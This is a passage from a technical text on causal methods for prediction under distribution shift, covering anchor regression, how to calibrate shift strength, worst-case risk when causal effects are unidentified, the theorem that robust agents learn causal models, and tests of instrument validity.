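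Cross-validation also assumes that future environments will differ from past ones in the way that past ones differ from each other. Rothenhäusler and colleagues state this assumption, and their result for separate environments makes it precise. Even when the assumption holds, a few environments support only weak conclusions. If the next environment arises in the same way as $m$ earlier ones, each of the $m+1$ is equally likely to have the largest shift, so the chance that the next shift is larger than all the earlier ones is $1/(m+1)$. With six databases this chance is 14 per cent, and reducing it to 5 per cent requires 19 databases.

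Ordinary regularisation also affects the choice of $\gamma$. Londschien and colleagues combined anchor regression with an elastic net, a mixture of the lasso penalty and a penalty on squared coefficients. When they made the penalty ten times stronger, the best $\gamma$ fell by a factor of about ten. They know of no earlier work that observed or explained this pattern, and they did not see it clearly in their tree-based version. In a regularised linear model, an analyst who expects shifts twice as large as those in training therefore cannot just set $\gamma = 4$. Cross-validation can still find a $\gamma$ that predicts well, but that value no longer measures the size of a shift.

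### Environments with few cases

Sampling noise in the environment averages also separates the nominal strength from the one that takes effect. With $n_e$ cases in every environment, the effective strength cannot exceed $n_e$, as the section on anchor regression explained. Solving its formula for the nominal value shows what an analyst must enter to obtain an effective strength $g$:

$$\gamma = \frac{g\,(n_e - 1)}{n_e - g}.$$

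For $g = 5$, this is 5.2 with 100 cases per environment, 9 with ten and 25 with six. With five cases, no setting is large enough.

The formula assumes independent cases. If an environment is one patient and the cases are that patient's hourly readings, consecutive readings resemble each other. The average of 24 readings may then be no more precise than the average of three or four independent ones, which lowers the limit. For neural networks, the relevant number is how many cases each environment has in a training batch. Londschien drew 32 taxi trips from each pick-up zone per batch, so the limit would have been 32 without a correction for the noise, although the data contained millions of trips. A $\gamma$ from one study therefore does not carry over to another with smaller environments.

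### Limits on a named mechanism

Someone who knows a mechanism well may be able to give a limit without statistical theory. A hospital manager, for example, can say whether the share of patients who get a laboratory test might double, but not whether a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.06 is plausible. For a yes-or-no variable, the bound on the log-odds translates directly into such shares. An increase of 2 in the log-odds raises a testing rate of 1 per cent to 7 per cent and a rate of 50 per cent to 88 per cent.

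Records from other sites help to set the limit. In the sepsis study of the previous section, one hospital ordered tests for 11 per cent of patients and a similar one for 23 per cent, a difference of about 0.9 in log-odds. A limit of 0.5 would therefore be too low, though a third hospital might differ by more than 0.9. Test orders are easy to count, and 10,000 patients are enough to estimate a rate of 11 per cent to within about half a percentage point. The worst-subpopulation proportion is harder to judge because, as the previous section showed, a seemingly moderate 20 per cent can correspond to an implausible testing policy.

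A single bound on several mechanisms has some of the vagueness of a radius. The experiment with synthetic faces limited the length of a vector of 31 changes in log-odds to $\lambda = 2$. This permits a change of 2 in one of them alone or of 0.36 in each of them at once. Few experts could say whether that is realistic. The calculation also works with any single quadratic constraint, so an expert can set a wider limit for lipstick, which follows fashion, than for baldness.

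An analyst who cannot settle on a limit can report the loss for a range of limits, as Thams and colleagues did for the synthetic faces. Readers who know the mechanism are best placed to judge which limit is realistic, and they can then look up the loss for it.

### Unlabelled data from the deployment site

Many sites can supply records of their patients long before the outcomes are known. Under the model of Kostin and colleagues, such records bound the size of the shift. Since $X = v + \eta$ and the shift is independent of the noise,

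$$\mathbb{E}[XX^\top] = \mathbb{E}[vv^\top] + \Sigma_\eta.$$

The left-hand side is therefore at least as large as the second moment of the shift in every direction. Kostin and colleagues propose using it as $V_{\max}$. The bound is somewhat loose because it includes $\Sigma_\eta$, the spread that $X$ has without any shift. If the training data contain an unshifted environment, as their model assumes, the analyst can estimate $\Sigma_\eta$ there and subtract it.

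If $X$ shifts by $\sqrt5$ in the small model, its second moment at the new site is 7. Subtracting the unshifted variance of 2 gives the correct squared shift, 5. Using the loose bound of 7 instead changes the coefficient from 1.29 to 1.22 and raises the error only slightly, from 4.43 to 4.46.

The more serious limitation is the assumption that shifts act on the predictors alone. As earlier sections showed, the predictors look the same whether $X$ or the hidden variable $H$ has shifted, and a change in the outcome's mechanism may not affect them at all. Unlabelled data therefore determine the size of a shift only if the analyst already knows where it acts.

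### A small labelled sample

Observing outcomes removes much of this ambiguity, and the first few dozen help the most. In the small model with $X$ shifted by $\sqrt5$, least squares has an error of 5.44 and the predictor with $\gamma = 5$ has an error of 4.43. The difference between their squared errors on a single case has a standard deviation of about 3.7, so about 50 labelled cases are enough to make the expected difference twice its standard error.

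Londschien and colleagues used labelled patients in this way. They drew samples of 25 patients and upwards from a target hospital and chose $\gamma$ from the values 1, 2, 4 and so on by cross-validation within the sample. At the same time they adjusted the model itself. For linear models they minimised

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top b)^2 + \tau\,\|b - b_{\text{source}}\|^2$$

over the target patients, where $b_{\text{source}}$ is the anchor regression estimate from the other hospitals and $\tau$ determines how closely the new coefficients must follow it.

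Once labels are available, such an adjustment may help more than a well-chosen strength. In the small model, an analyst with 50 labelled cases could keep the least-squares coefficient and correct only the average prediction. The error would be about 3.3, compared with 4.43 for the best-protected predictor. The correction is valid only for the site that supplied the labels, so a company that sells one model to many hospitals still needs to choose a strength.

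Londschien and colleagues also used labelled data to measure how far a site is from the training data. They asked how many local patients it would take to train a model on that hospital's data alone that matches the model trained elsewhere. If a few patients are enough, the outside data are of little use and the hospital is dissimilar. It took roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients for five of the six main databases, but only about 100 for the children's hospital when the task was to predict blood levels of lactate or creatinine. Unlike a comparison of errors, this measure isn't distorted by differences in how hard prediction is at each site, but it depends on the prediction task and doesn't give the direction of the shift.

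### The same evidence applied to a radius

Each of these kinds of evidence could also inform the radius of an unstructured ball, so the comparison should be made on equal terms.

A single dataset from one set of conditions contains no information about how far the future distribution will be from the training distribution. It does determine how large a radius must be to allow for sampling error, but that radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows, however much the distribution later changes. Anchor regression has the same limitation, because with only one environment the average training shift is zero and every value of $\gamma$ gives the same predictor.

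With data from several past hospitals, the analyst can compute how far each one lies from the others and take the largest distance as the radius. The chance that the next hospital lies further away is again $1/(m+1)$, under the same assumption that it resembles the earlier ones. A causal model has no advantage here, because the analyst chooses its shift strength from the same history and under the same assumption.

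A strength is easier to estimate than a divergence because it depends on averages of a few quantities rather than on the whole joint distribution. Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution with 100 variables to each of two samples of 10,000 patients from the same hospital. Each fit has 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. The true divergence is zero, but the estimated one will be about 0.5, roughly the number of parameters divided by the sample size. The change in testing rates from 11 to 23 per cent has a divergence of only 0.06. In anchor regression, the quantity that matters is the squared mean residual of a fixed predictor, which sampling noise inflates by only one ten-thousandth of the residual variance. The example is not extreme, since the intensive care models had between 100 and 200 predictors. Real data are also not normal, which makes a divergence harder to estimate.

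The Kullback–Leibler divergence can also be infinite when one distribution contains cases that are impossible under the other. Most of the intensive care databases exclude children, so the divergence of a children's hospital from any of these is infinite because of age alone, and no finite radius covers it. The difference in mean age is finite, and a large enough $\gamma$ can cover it if the anchor shifted age in the training data, though a linear model fitted to adults may not apply to infants. The Wasserstein distance also stays finite, but estimates of it converge very slowly when there are many variables.

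An analyst can set the radius without estimating the divergence, by holding out whole environments, as before, and using the errors on them. For normal data and squared error, the worst-case error over a ball is the same multiple of the training error for every linear predictor, as shown earlier, so the analyst can convert an observed increase in error into a radius. If the worst held-out error was 1.5 times the training error, the matching radius is 0.047.

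This calibration is simple and uses one number per environment. But it measures the smallest distance that could have caused the increase in error, which can be far below the actual distance. When $X$ shifts by $\sqrt5$ in the small model, the error of the predictor $2X$ rises from 3 to 8. The matching radius is 0.34, although the shifted distribution lies at a distance of 2.08. The calibrated ball therefore does not contain the shift used to calibrate it, and its bound may fail for another predictor. The calibration also does not improve the predictor, since in the normal case every radius leads to the same one. It only summarizes past errors, which the analyst could report without a radius.

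Londschien describes a compromise that places a radius on the mix of environments instead of on the cases. The criterion keeps the average residual variance and takes the worst case of the squared mean residuals over all reweightings of the environments within the radius. With the chi-squared divergence, half the average squared change in the weights, and a small $\rho$, the penalty is $\gamma$ times

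$$\mathbb{E}[Z] + \sqrt{2\rho\,\operatorname{Var}(Z)}, \qquad Z = (P_A R)^2.$$

The radius then determines how many standard deviations to add to the average squared mean residual. The analyst doesn't have to estimate a divergence in 100 dimensions, but must now choose both $\rho$ and $\gamma$.

Unlabelled data from the deployment site have opposite effects on the two kinds of set. The divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their predictor distributions plus a non-negative term for the change in $Y$ given $X$:

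$$D(Q_{XY}\,\|\,P_{XY}) = D(Q_X\,\|\,P_X) + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[D(Q_{Y\mid X}\,\|\,P_{Y\mid X})\big].$$

The predictors therefore give only a lower limit for the radius. In the example with $X$ shifted by $\sqrt5$, the first term is 1.25 and the second 0.83, so a ball with a radius of 1.25 around the unshifted distribution would not cover the shift. Under the causal assumption that only the predictors receive shifts, the same records give an upper limit for the strength, as shown above, but this limit is valid only if the assumption holds.

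With labelled data, the analyst can also estimate the second term, at least when there are few variables, but can measure the loss directly as well. The table shows what each kind of evidence determines.

| Evidence | Radius around the joint distribution | Strength along known directions |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset from one environment | Allowance for sampling error only | Nothing, because the data contain no shift to multiply |
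| $m$ past environments | A history of distances, hard to estimate with many variables and infinite for some divergences if supports differ. The next distance exceeds all earlier ones with probability $1/(m+1)$ if the next environment resembles the others | The typical size of past shifts in each direction. A quantile or cross-validation gives the multiple of it, under the same assumption about the next environment |
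| Unlabelled deployment data | A lower limit | An upper limit on shifts in the predictors, if nothing else receives a shift |
| Labelled deployment data | The distance of that site, if there are few variables, and its loss in any case | The strength that predicts best at that site, from about 50 cases in the small model |

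## What if the training data do not determine the worst case?

A strength scales the shifts in the training data, so no strength covers a direction in which those data never shifted. Suppose hospitals treat a disease with two drugs, and those giving more of drug 1 also give proportionally more of drug 2. Comparing the hospitals shows the effect of raising both doses together but not the effect of either drug alone, because one effective drug and one useless one could produce the same records as two moderately effective drugs. If the next hospital raises only the dose of drug 1, the training data do not determine how its patients' outcomes will change or how large a predictor's error will become.

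Anchor regression does not cover such a shift, so an analyst who expects one needs another bound.

### One predictor and no anchor

The smallest example has one predictor, a linear model and normal distributions. Christiansen and colleagues note that the data generally do not identify the causal effect in this case. Removing the anchor from the small model of the earlier sections gives $X = H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$. Then $X$ has variance 2, $Y$ has variance 11 and their covariance is 4. Because the data are normal, more observations only make the estimates of these numbers and of the means more precise.

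Now let an analyst try any other causal coefficient $\beta$ and attribute the rest of $Y$ to noise and hidden influences, $\xi = Y - \beta X$. This gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,\xi) = 4 - 2\beta, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\xi) = 11 - 8\beta + 2\beta^2.$$

Every value of $\beta$ gives a valid model that reproduces the data exactly. At $\beta = 1$, hidden confounding accounts for half of the covariance between $X$ and $Y$. At $\beta = 2$, there is no confounding, and the effect of $X$ on $Y$ accounts for all of the covariance.

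The models disagree once something shifts $X$ by $t$, because $Y$ then rises by $\beta t$. The predictor $bX$ has the risk

$$2b^2 - 8b + 11 + (\beta - b)^2 t^2.$$

The data determine everything except $\beta$. For $t^2 = 5$, the least-squares predictor $2X$ has a risk of 8 if $\beta = 1$ and 3 if $\beta = 2$.

An analyst who knows from other sources that $\beta$ lies between 1 and 2 can still obtain a guarantee. The coefficient 1.5 has a risk of 4.75 at both ends of the interval. A lower coefficient does worse if $\beta = 2$ and a higher one does worse if $\beta = 1$, so 1.5 minimizes the worst-case risk. The table repeats the calculation for other states of knowledge.

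| What the analyst knows about $\beta$ | Best coefficient | Guaranteed risk for shifts up to $t^2 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1.29 | 4.43 |
| Exactly 2 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.75 |
| Between 0 and 2 | 1 | 10.00 |
| Between $-2$ and 2 | 0 | 31.00 |
| Nothing | None | None |

A narrow interval is nearly as good as exact knowledge if the true value is 1, but a wide one makes the guarantee almost useless. At $\pm 2$, the best predictor ignores $X$.

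Christiansen and colleagues point out that in linear models with non-normal noise, the shape of the distribution can identify the causal function even without an instrument. An analyst with clearly skewed data may therefore be better off than the table suggests, but the analysis would then rely on the linear model for more than averages and variances.

### The worst case over every model that fits

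Kostin and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They use the model of the previous section, $X = v + \eta$ and $Y = X^\top\beta + \xi$, with shifts $v$ that act on the predictors alone. The parameters are the causal coefficients $\beta$ and the covariances of the noise terms. If the analyst knew them, the worst-case risk over shifts with $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq V_{\max}$ would be

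$$(\beta - b)^\top(\Sigma_\eta + V_{\max})(\beta - b) + 2(\beta - b)^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi} + \sigma_\xi^2,$$

where $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the variance of $\xi$. The previous section gave the coefficients that minimise this risk.

Two sets of parameters are observationally equivalent if they imply the same means and covariances of $X$ and $Y$ in every training environment. Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk of a predictor as its largest risk over all permitted shifts and all parameters observationally equivalent to the true ones. The smallest such risk that any predictor achieves is the best guarantee any algorithm can obtain from those data.

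If a shift moves the average of the predictors by $\mu$, it moves the average outcome by $\beta^\top\mu$, so the training data determine $\beta$ along the direction $\mu$. Differences in spread between training environments also help determine $\beta$. Let $S$ be the space spanned by the training shifts, and let $\beta^S$ be the part of $\beta$ that lies in $S$. If we add to $\beta^S$ any vector perpendicular to $S$, the resulting model fits the training data equally well, because a different amount of hidden confounding can compensate for the change.

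This ambiguity does not matter if $S$ contains every direction, because the data then identify $\beta$ completely. It also does not matter if future shifts stay inside $S$, which is why anchor regression can compute its worst case without knowing the causal coefficients.

In all other cases the worst case is infinite unless the analyst limits $\beta$. Kostin and colleagues assume that its length is at most $C$, a number that the analyst chooses. Since the data already fix $\beta^S$, the unknown part has a length of at most

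$$C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta^S\|^2}.$$

They split the permitted shifts into $V_{\max} = \gamma V_{\text{seen}} + \gamma' RR^\top$, where $V_{\text{seen}}$ covers directions inside $S$ and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors outside it. The worst-case robust risk is then

$$R_0(b) + \gamma(\beta^S - b)^\top V_{\text{seen}}(\beta^S - b) + \gamma'\big(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top b\|\big)^2,$$

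where $R_0(b)$ is the error in an environment without shifts. The middle term is the familiar protection along known directions. The last one grows with the weight that the predictor gives to unseen directions, but it does not vanish when that weight is zero, because an unseen shift can move the outcome even if the predictor ignores it.

The best predictor therefore gives no weight to the new directions when unseen shifts are large, and reduced weight when they are smaller. Stronger shifts along seen directions raise the best achievable risk only up to a limit. However, that risk grows without limit as $\gamma'$ increases, unless the training data and $C$ already determine $\beta$.

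### When existing methods fall short

A second predictor in the small model makes the comparison concrete. Let

$$X_1 = A + H_1 + \varepsilon_1, \quad X_2 = H_2 + \varepsilon_2, \quad Y = X_1 + X_2 + 2H_1 + 2H_2 + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where the anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The anchor moves only $X_1$, so the data reveal that $X_1$ has an effect of 1 and leave the effect of $X_2$ open. If the analyst sets $C = \sqrt5$, the effect of $X_2$ can be anything from $-2$ to 2. The table shows the risks of three predictors. In the last two columns, the squared shifts in $X_1$ and $X_2$ may add up to 5.

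| Predictor | Coefficients | Worst case, shifts in $X_1$ only, up to $\sqrt5$ | Worst case, shifts in both, effect of $X_2$ unknown | Worst case, shifts in both, effect of $X_2$ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 and 2 | 7.4 | 87.4 | 12.4 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 1.29 and 2 | 6.4 | 86.4 | 11.4 |
| Worst-case robust predictor | 1.29 and 0 | 14.4 | 34.4 | 19.4 |

Once $X_2$ can shift, anchor regression is hardly better than least squares, since both give $X_2$ the weight that fits the training data best. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, anchor regression is optimal only in the limit where unseen shifts vanish, and that its disadvantage grows in proportion to $\gamma'$, except in special cases, such as when the predictor already gives the unseen directions no weight. If all future shifts lie in new directions, anchor regression and least squares get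 worse at the same rate. The same holds for DRIG, the variant that also uses differences in spread. In simulations with normally distributed data, the errors of anchor regression and least squares grew much faster with the unseen shifts than the error of the worst-case robust predictor. In an experiment on gene expression, anchor regression and DRIG did worse than least squares once some shifts were in new directions.

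The last column shows that the robust predictor does worse than both of the others if the true effect of $X_2$ is 1, as it is in this model. The robust predictor minimises the risk under the most damaging model that fits the data, and that model may be far from the truth. An analyst with reason to believe that the effect of $X_2$ is positive would do better to use that knowledge than a symmetric bound.

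The bound $C$ also depends on the units of measurement. Recording a dose in grams instead of milligrams multiplies its coefficient by 1,000, so a single limit on the length of $\beta$ is strict for some predictors and loose for others. $S$ is also hard to estimate, because in a finite sample the environments appear to have moved a little in every direction, and the analyst must decide which movements are real. Kostin and colleagues show that their estimate converges to the right predictor if the estimated directions converge to the true ones, which happens, for example, when the analyst knows how many directions the environments moved in.

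Other knowledge can replace a numerical bound. Kostin and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, who assume that the analyst knows the causal graph. New data are often better than either a bound or such knowledge. Because Kostin and colleagues' method finds the model under which a predictor would perform worst, they suggest using it to choose the next experiment. In the two-drug example, that could be a trial that varies only the dose of drug 1.

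### Outside the observed range

If we don't assume linearity, the training data may not determine the worst case even for a shift in a direction they cover. Suppose $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $f$ is the causal function and $X$ is the dose of a drug, and an instrument identifies $f$ exactly for doses from 0 to 2. If a future hospital gives a dose of 3, the benefit may keep growing or level off, or the drug may become toxic.

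Christiansen and colleagues prove that no method can solve this problem if $f$ may be any continuous function. For every predictor and every number $c$, some model matches the training distribution and gives the predictor a worst-case risk at least $c$ above the best achievable. Changing $f$ just outside the observed range is enough to construct such a model.

A guarantee requires a restricted class of functions, in which the values inside the range of the training data determine the values outside it. Linear functions have this property, as do weighted sums of a fixed set of suitable functions, and smooth functions that continue in a straight line beyond the data. Christiansen and colleagues used the last of these classes in a method called NILE, which fits a flexible curve inside an interval, with the anchor as an instrument, and extends it linearly. We cannot confirm from the data inside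 the interval that the linear extension is right.

A limit on the slope gives a weaker guarantee. If $f$ never changes by more than $K$ per unit of $X$, two functions that agree up to the edge of the data can differ by at most $2K\delta$ at a distance $\delta$ beyond it. When the shift also removes the influence of hidden confounders on $X$, as random assignment of doses would, the excess worst-case risk is at most

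$$4K^2\delta^2.$$

With $K = 1$, this is 1 at a distance of half a unit and 16 at two units. The slope limit plays the same role as $C$ in the linear model, and the analyst also has to supply it from outside the data.

The training data may also leave the anchor's own effect undetermined, even when $f$ is linear. In the small model with one predictor, $\gamma = 5$ covers anchor values up to 2.24 if the anchor's effect on $X$ is linear. But the training data contain only the anchor values $-1$ and $+1$, so if the effect is not linear, setting the anchor to 2 might move $X$ by 50. The anchor regression coefficient would then have a risk of 208, while the causal coefficient has a risk of 5 however far $X$ moves. Christiansen and colleagues prove that when the anchor's effect can be any continuous function and there is hidden confounding, every predictor except the causal one can do arbitrarily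 badly at new anchor values. Anchor regression's compromise between prediction and caution therefore depends on linearity in the anchor as well as in the predictors.

*Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) derives guarantees for bounded shifts in non-linear models by learning a representation, a transformation of the data that a predictor can use. Christiansen and colleagues' result implies that any such guarantee either holds only within the observed range or requires some restriction on the functions.

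### What low regret requires

The gaps so far arise because an analyst lacks causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that no learning method can do without this knowledge when the set of shifts is large enough.

Their result concerns regret, the difference between an agent's expected performance under a shift and the best performance possible under that shift. Return to the example with one predictor and no anchor, and tell the agent that $X$ has shifted by $t$. The best prediction is

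$$\beta t + 2(X - t) = 2X - (2 - \beta)\,t,$$

with an error of 3 whatever $\beta$ is. An agent that always predicts this way must change its answer by $2 - \beta$ for each unit of shift, so anyone who compares its answers with and without a shift can calculate $\beta$. Zero regret is impossible without the causal coefficient.

A small worst-case risk requires much less. If $\beta = 1$, the fixed predictor $bX$ with $b = 1$ has an error of 5 under every shift of $X$, and so a regret of 2. The theorem therefore does not apply to anchor regression, which is designed to bound the risk over a limited set of shifts.

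Richens and Everitt work with variables that take finitely many values and form a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a causal graph and a conditional distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The network must include all common causes of its variables. An agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a known utility. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as a constant. The decision must not affect the utility through the environment, so the setting covers prediction but not treatment. The best decision must also depend on the distribution of the environment.

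Under these conditions, the optimal decisions for all such shifts determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility. This holds for almost all environments. The only exceptions are finely tuned, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of another but never the expected utility.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its prediction. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ are yes-or-no variables and that the agent earns 1 for predicting $Y$ correctly. Setting $X$ to 1 makes $Y = 1$ with probability 0.8, so the agent predicts 1. Suppose that, with probability $q$, this intervention is replaced by one that sets $Y$ to 0. The probability that $Y = 1$ falls to $0.8(1-q)$, and the best prediction switches to 0 at $q = 0.375$. An observer who knows only this value of $q$ can solve $p(1-q) = \tfrac12$ and recover $p = 0.8$. A similar calculation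 gives the probability that $Y = 1$ when $X$ is set to 0. If $Y$ caused $X$ instead, the two probabilities would be equal.

An agent with small regret may switch slightly too early or too late. With regret of up to 0.05, the recovered probability lies between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered model grows linearly with the regret when the regret is small, although weak causal links may be lost. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

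The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including the outcome itself and variables that the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer shifts requires only part of the causal model, but they do not prove this. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect the environment, such as a robot in a factory. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about goals instead of shifts. An agent that reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict how its environment responds to its actions.

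One objection is that real agents must detect a shift through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent receives a description of it. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* replies that coping without the description is harder, since an agent that can do so could also be given the description and ignore it. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, an online commentary, raises another objection, which this reply does not address. The theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent uses such a model internally.

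If an algorithm could turn a training set into low-regret decisions for all these shifts, the causal model could be recovered from that training set. Richens and Everitt conclude that such transfer problems contain a hidden causal discovery problem. When the only data are joint records of $X$ and $Y$ from one environment, the direction of causation generally cannot be recovered, so no algorithm can succeed without further assumptions. Unlabelled records from shifted environments can help, because if $Y$ causes $X$, a change in how common $Y$ is also changes the distribution of $X$, which could in principle reveal the direction.

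## Which parts of the causal assumption can be tested?

The causal assumption combines several claims, and data can test them to different degrees. Anchor regression requires that nothing in the system causes the anchor. Mechanism-based methods require a correct causal graph, and both methods require future shifts to follow the assumed routes.

### Does anything cause the anchor?

The means and covariances of $X$, $Y$ and $A$ cannot refute the assumption that nothing else in the model causes the anchor and that the noise is uncorrelated with it. Whatever their values, regressing $X$ and $Y$ on $A$ gives coefficients that can be taken as the anchor's effects and residuals that can be attributed to noise and hidden variables. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the anchor, so the result is a valid anchor model.

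The assumption can still be false. Suppose that in the small model without its anchor, $X = H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, $Y$ measures how ill patients are and determines which hospital they go to. The hospitals' averages of $X$ and $Y$ then differ in the ratio 4 to 11, which is the ratio of the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ to the variance of $Y$. With the hospital as anchor, the coefficient approaches $11/4 = 2.75$ as $\gamma$ grows. The causal effect is 1, and neither a shift in $X$ nor a shift in $H$ moves the averages in that ratio. The mistake can be detected only by knowing how patients reach the hospital. For bicycle rentals, the date is a safer anchor because rentals cannot change it.

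Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the noise is fully independent of the anchor. An analyst can check this by comparing how much patients vary around the average in each hospital. With 1,000 patients per hospital and normal data, the ratio of two estimated variances has a standard error of about 6 per cent, so a difference of 20 per cent would be detectable. Londschien's weaker condition cannot be tested this way.

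### Does the anchor act only through the predictors?

An instrument must affect the outcome only through the predictors, but an anchor may also affect it in other ways. An anchor can therefore fail a test of instrument validity and still be a valid anchor. The test matters if an analyst wants to claim that the guarantee covers shifts in the predictors alone.

For variables with finitely many values, Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, derived an inequality that every instrument must satisfy:

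$$\max_x \sum_y \max_z P(x, y \mid z) \le 1.$$

Let $z$ be the hospital, $x$ whether a patient gets a drug and $y$ whether the patient recovers. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients at one hospital go untreated and stay ill, while 60 per cent at another go untreated and recover. If the hospital is an instrument, both hospitals have the same mix of patients, and a patient's outcome without the drug does not depend on the hospital. Then at least 70 per cent of that mix would stay ill without the drug and at least 60 per cent would recover without it. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so the hospital cannot be an instrument.

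The inequality detects only large violations. If each hospital treats half of its patients, it holds even when every patient at one hospital recovers and none does at the other. The causal assumption allows this outcome, because half of the patients could recover only with the drug and receive it only at the first hospital, while the other half recover only without it and receive it only at the second. Pearl shows that a tighter version, which this example violates, follows from monotonicity, the assumption that any patient who would get the drug at the hospital that uses it less would also get it at the one that uses it more.

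According to *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012), the inequality captures every testable implication when all three variables are binary, but not when the instrument takes three values. In *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*, Miranda (2026) derives further conditions for a finite number of treatments that let an analyst distinguish a direct effect of the instrument on the outcome from a violation of monotonicity.

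The causal assumption is harder to test when predictors are continuous, as they usually are in anchor regression. Pearl showed that an instrument model can reproduce any joint normal distribution of instrument, predictor and outcome in which the instrument and the predictor are correlated. He conjectured that no distribution could refute an instrument when the predictor is continuous. Gunsilius proved this in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018), so even unlimited data could not refute an instrument in that setting. The proof constructs very irregular functions, which jump almost everywhere. If either the instrument's effect on the predictor or the predictor's effect on the outcome is continuous, the assumption does have testable consequences in theory. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (Guo,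 Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for continuous predictors, such as drug doses, in models with additive noise, but the test detects every invalid instrument only under extra conditions.

The Sargan–Hansen test, or J test, is a standard check for a linear model with more anchors than predictors. It measures whether different anchors, used as instruments, give estimates of the causal coefficients that agree. If one anchor moves $X$ in the small model and another moves $H$, the estimates are 1 and 3, and the test rejects with enough data. If both anchors move $H$, both estimates are 3 and the test passes, although neither anchor is a valid instrument. A rejection may also come from a wrong functional form instead of an invalid instrument, as *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) points out.

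When there are as many anchors as predictors, the fit makes the residuals uncorrelated with the anchors whether or not the causal assumption holds, so the J test can't detect a violation. In *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models*, Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2025) avoid this problem by testing a stronger assumption, that the average error is zero at every value of the instrument. They split the data in two, fit the model on one part and train a machine learning method to predict its residuals from the instruments. On the other part, they refit the model and test whether those predictions correlate with the new residuals. The false alarm rate is correct in large samples even if the machine learning method predicts poorly.

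This test can detect, for example, direct harm to patients from very low or very high outdoor temperatures. It cannot detect a direct effect proportional to temperature if temperature also moves the predictor proportionally, because the predictor's coefficient absorbs the effect. The test also adds nothing when the anchor is a list of hospitals, because any function of the hospital is a weighted sum of the hospital indicators. With as many independent indicators as predictors, the residuals are already uncorrelated with every indicator.

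### Projectability and the two ends of the path

Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that the projectability condition holds if some linear predictor has an average residual of zero at every anchor value:

$$\min_b \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y - X^\top b))^2\big] = 0.$$

Equivalently, adding the column $\operatorname{Cov}(A,Y)$ to the matrix $\operatorname{Cov}(A,X)$ does not raise its rank.

An analyst can test this condition with the J statistic, but the conclusion differs from the one about instruments. Ten hospitals give nine independent differences in averages, and four predictors can absorb four of them. If the condition holds, the other five should be zero up to sampling error, so the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose 5 per cent threshold is 11.1. A rejection means that no choice of coefficients protects against unlimited shifts in the anchor's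 directions, but the guarantee at any finite $\gamma$ still holds. The condition holds automatically when the anchor has no more components than there are predictors and moves them in independent directions. In either case, passing does not show whether the anchor acts on the predictors, the outcome or a hidden variable.

Anchor stability is a more informative property. The solution at $\gamma = 0$, $b^0$, uses only variation within hospitals, and $b^{\to\infty}$ is the limit of the solutions as $\gamma$ grows. Anchor stability holds when the two are equal. Every solution in between is then the same, because $b^0$ minimises the first part of the anchor regression criterion and $b^{\to\infty}$ the second, and a vector that minimises both parts also minimises any weighted sum of them. If projectability also holds, the anchor explains none of the residual, and this predictor has the same risk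 under every shift in the anchor's directions, however large.

To see why agreement suggests that there is no confounding, let the hidden variable act on the outcome with strength $h$ and the anchor act on it directly with strength $d$:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + hH + dA + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Then $b^0 = 1 + h/2$ and $b^{\to\infty} = 1 + d$. Confounding adds $h/2$ to the first estimate, and a direct effect of the anchor adds $d$ to the second. The estimates agree if both distortions are absent or if $d$ happens to equal $h/2$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues rule out this kind of coincidence by assuming faithfulness, meaning that a partial correlation is zero only when the graph implies it. They prove that if the graph also has no loops, projectability holds and each predictor has an anchor acting directly on it, then agreement implies that the coefficients are total causal effects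 and that no hidden variable influences both a predictor and the outcome.

With finite data, the estimates may agree only because they are imprecise. Suppose $h = 2$ and $d = 0$, so the true endpoints are 2 and 1, but the anchor moves $X$ by only 0.1 instead of one unit. With 1,000 cases, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.7, so a test would usually miss this strong confounding.

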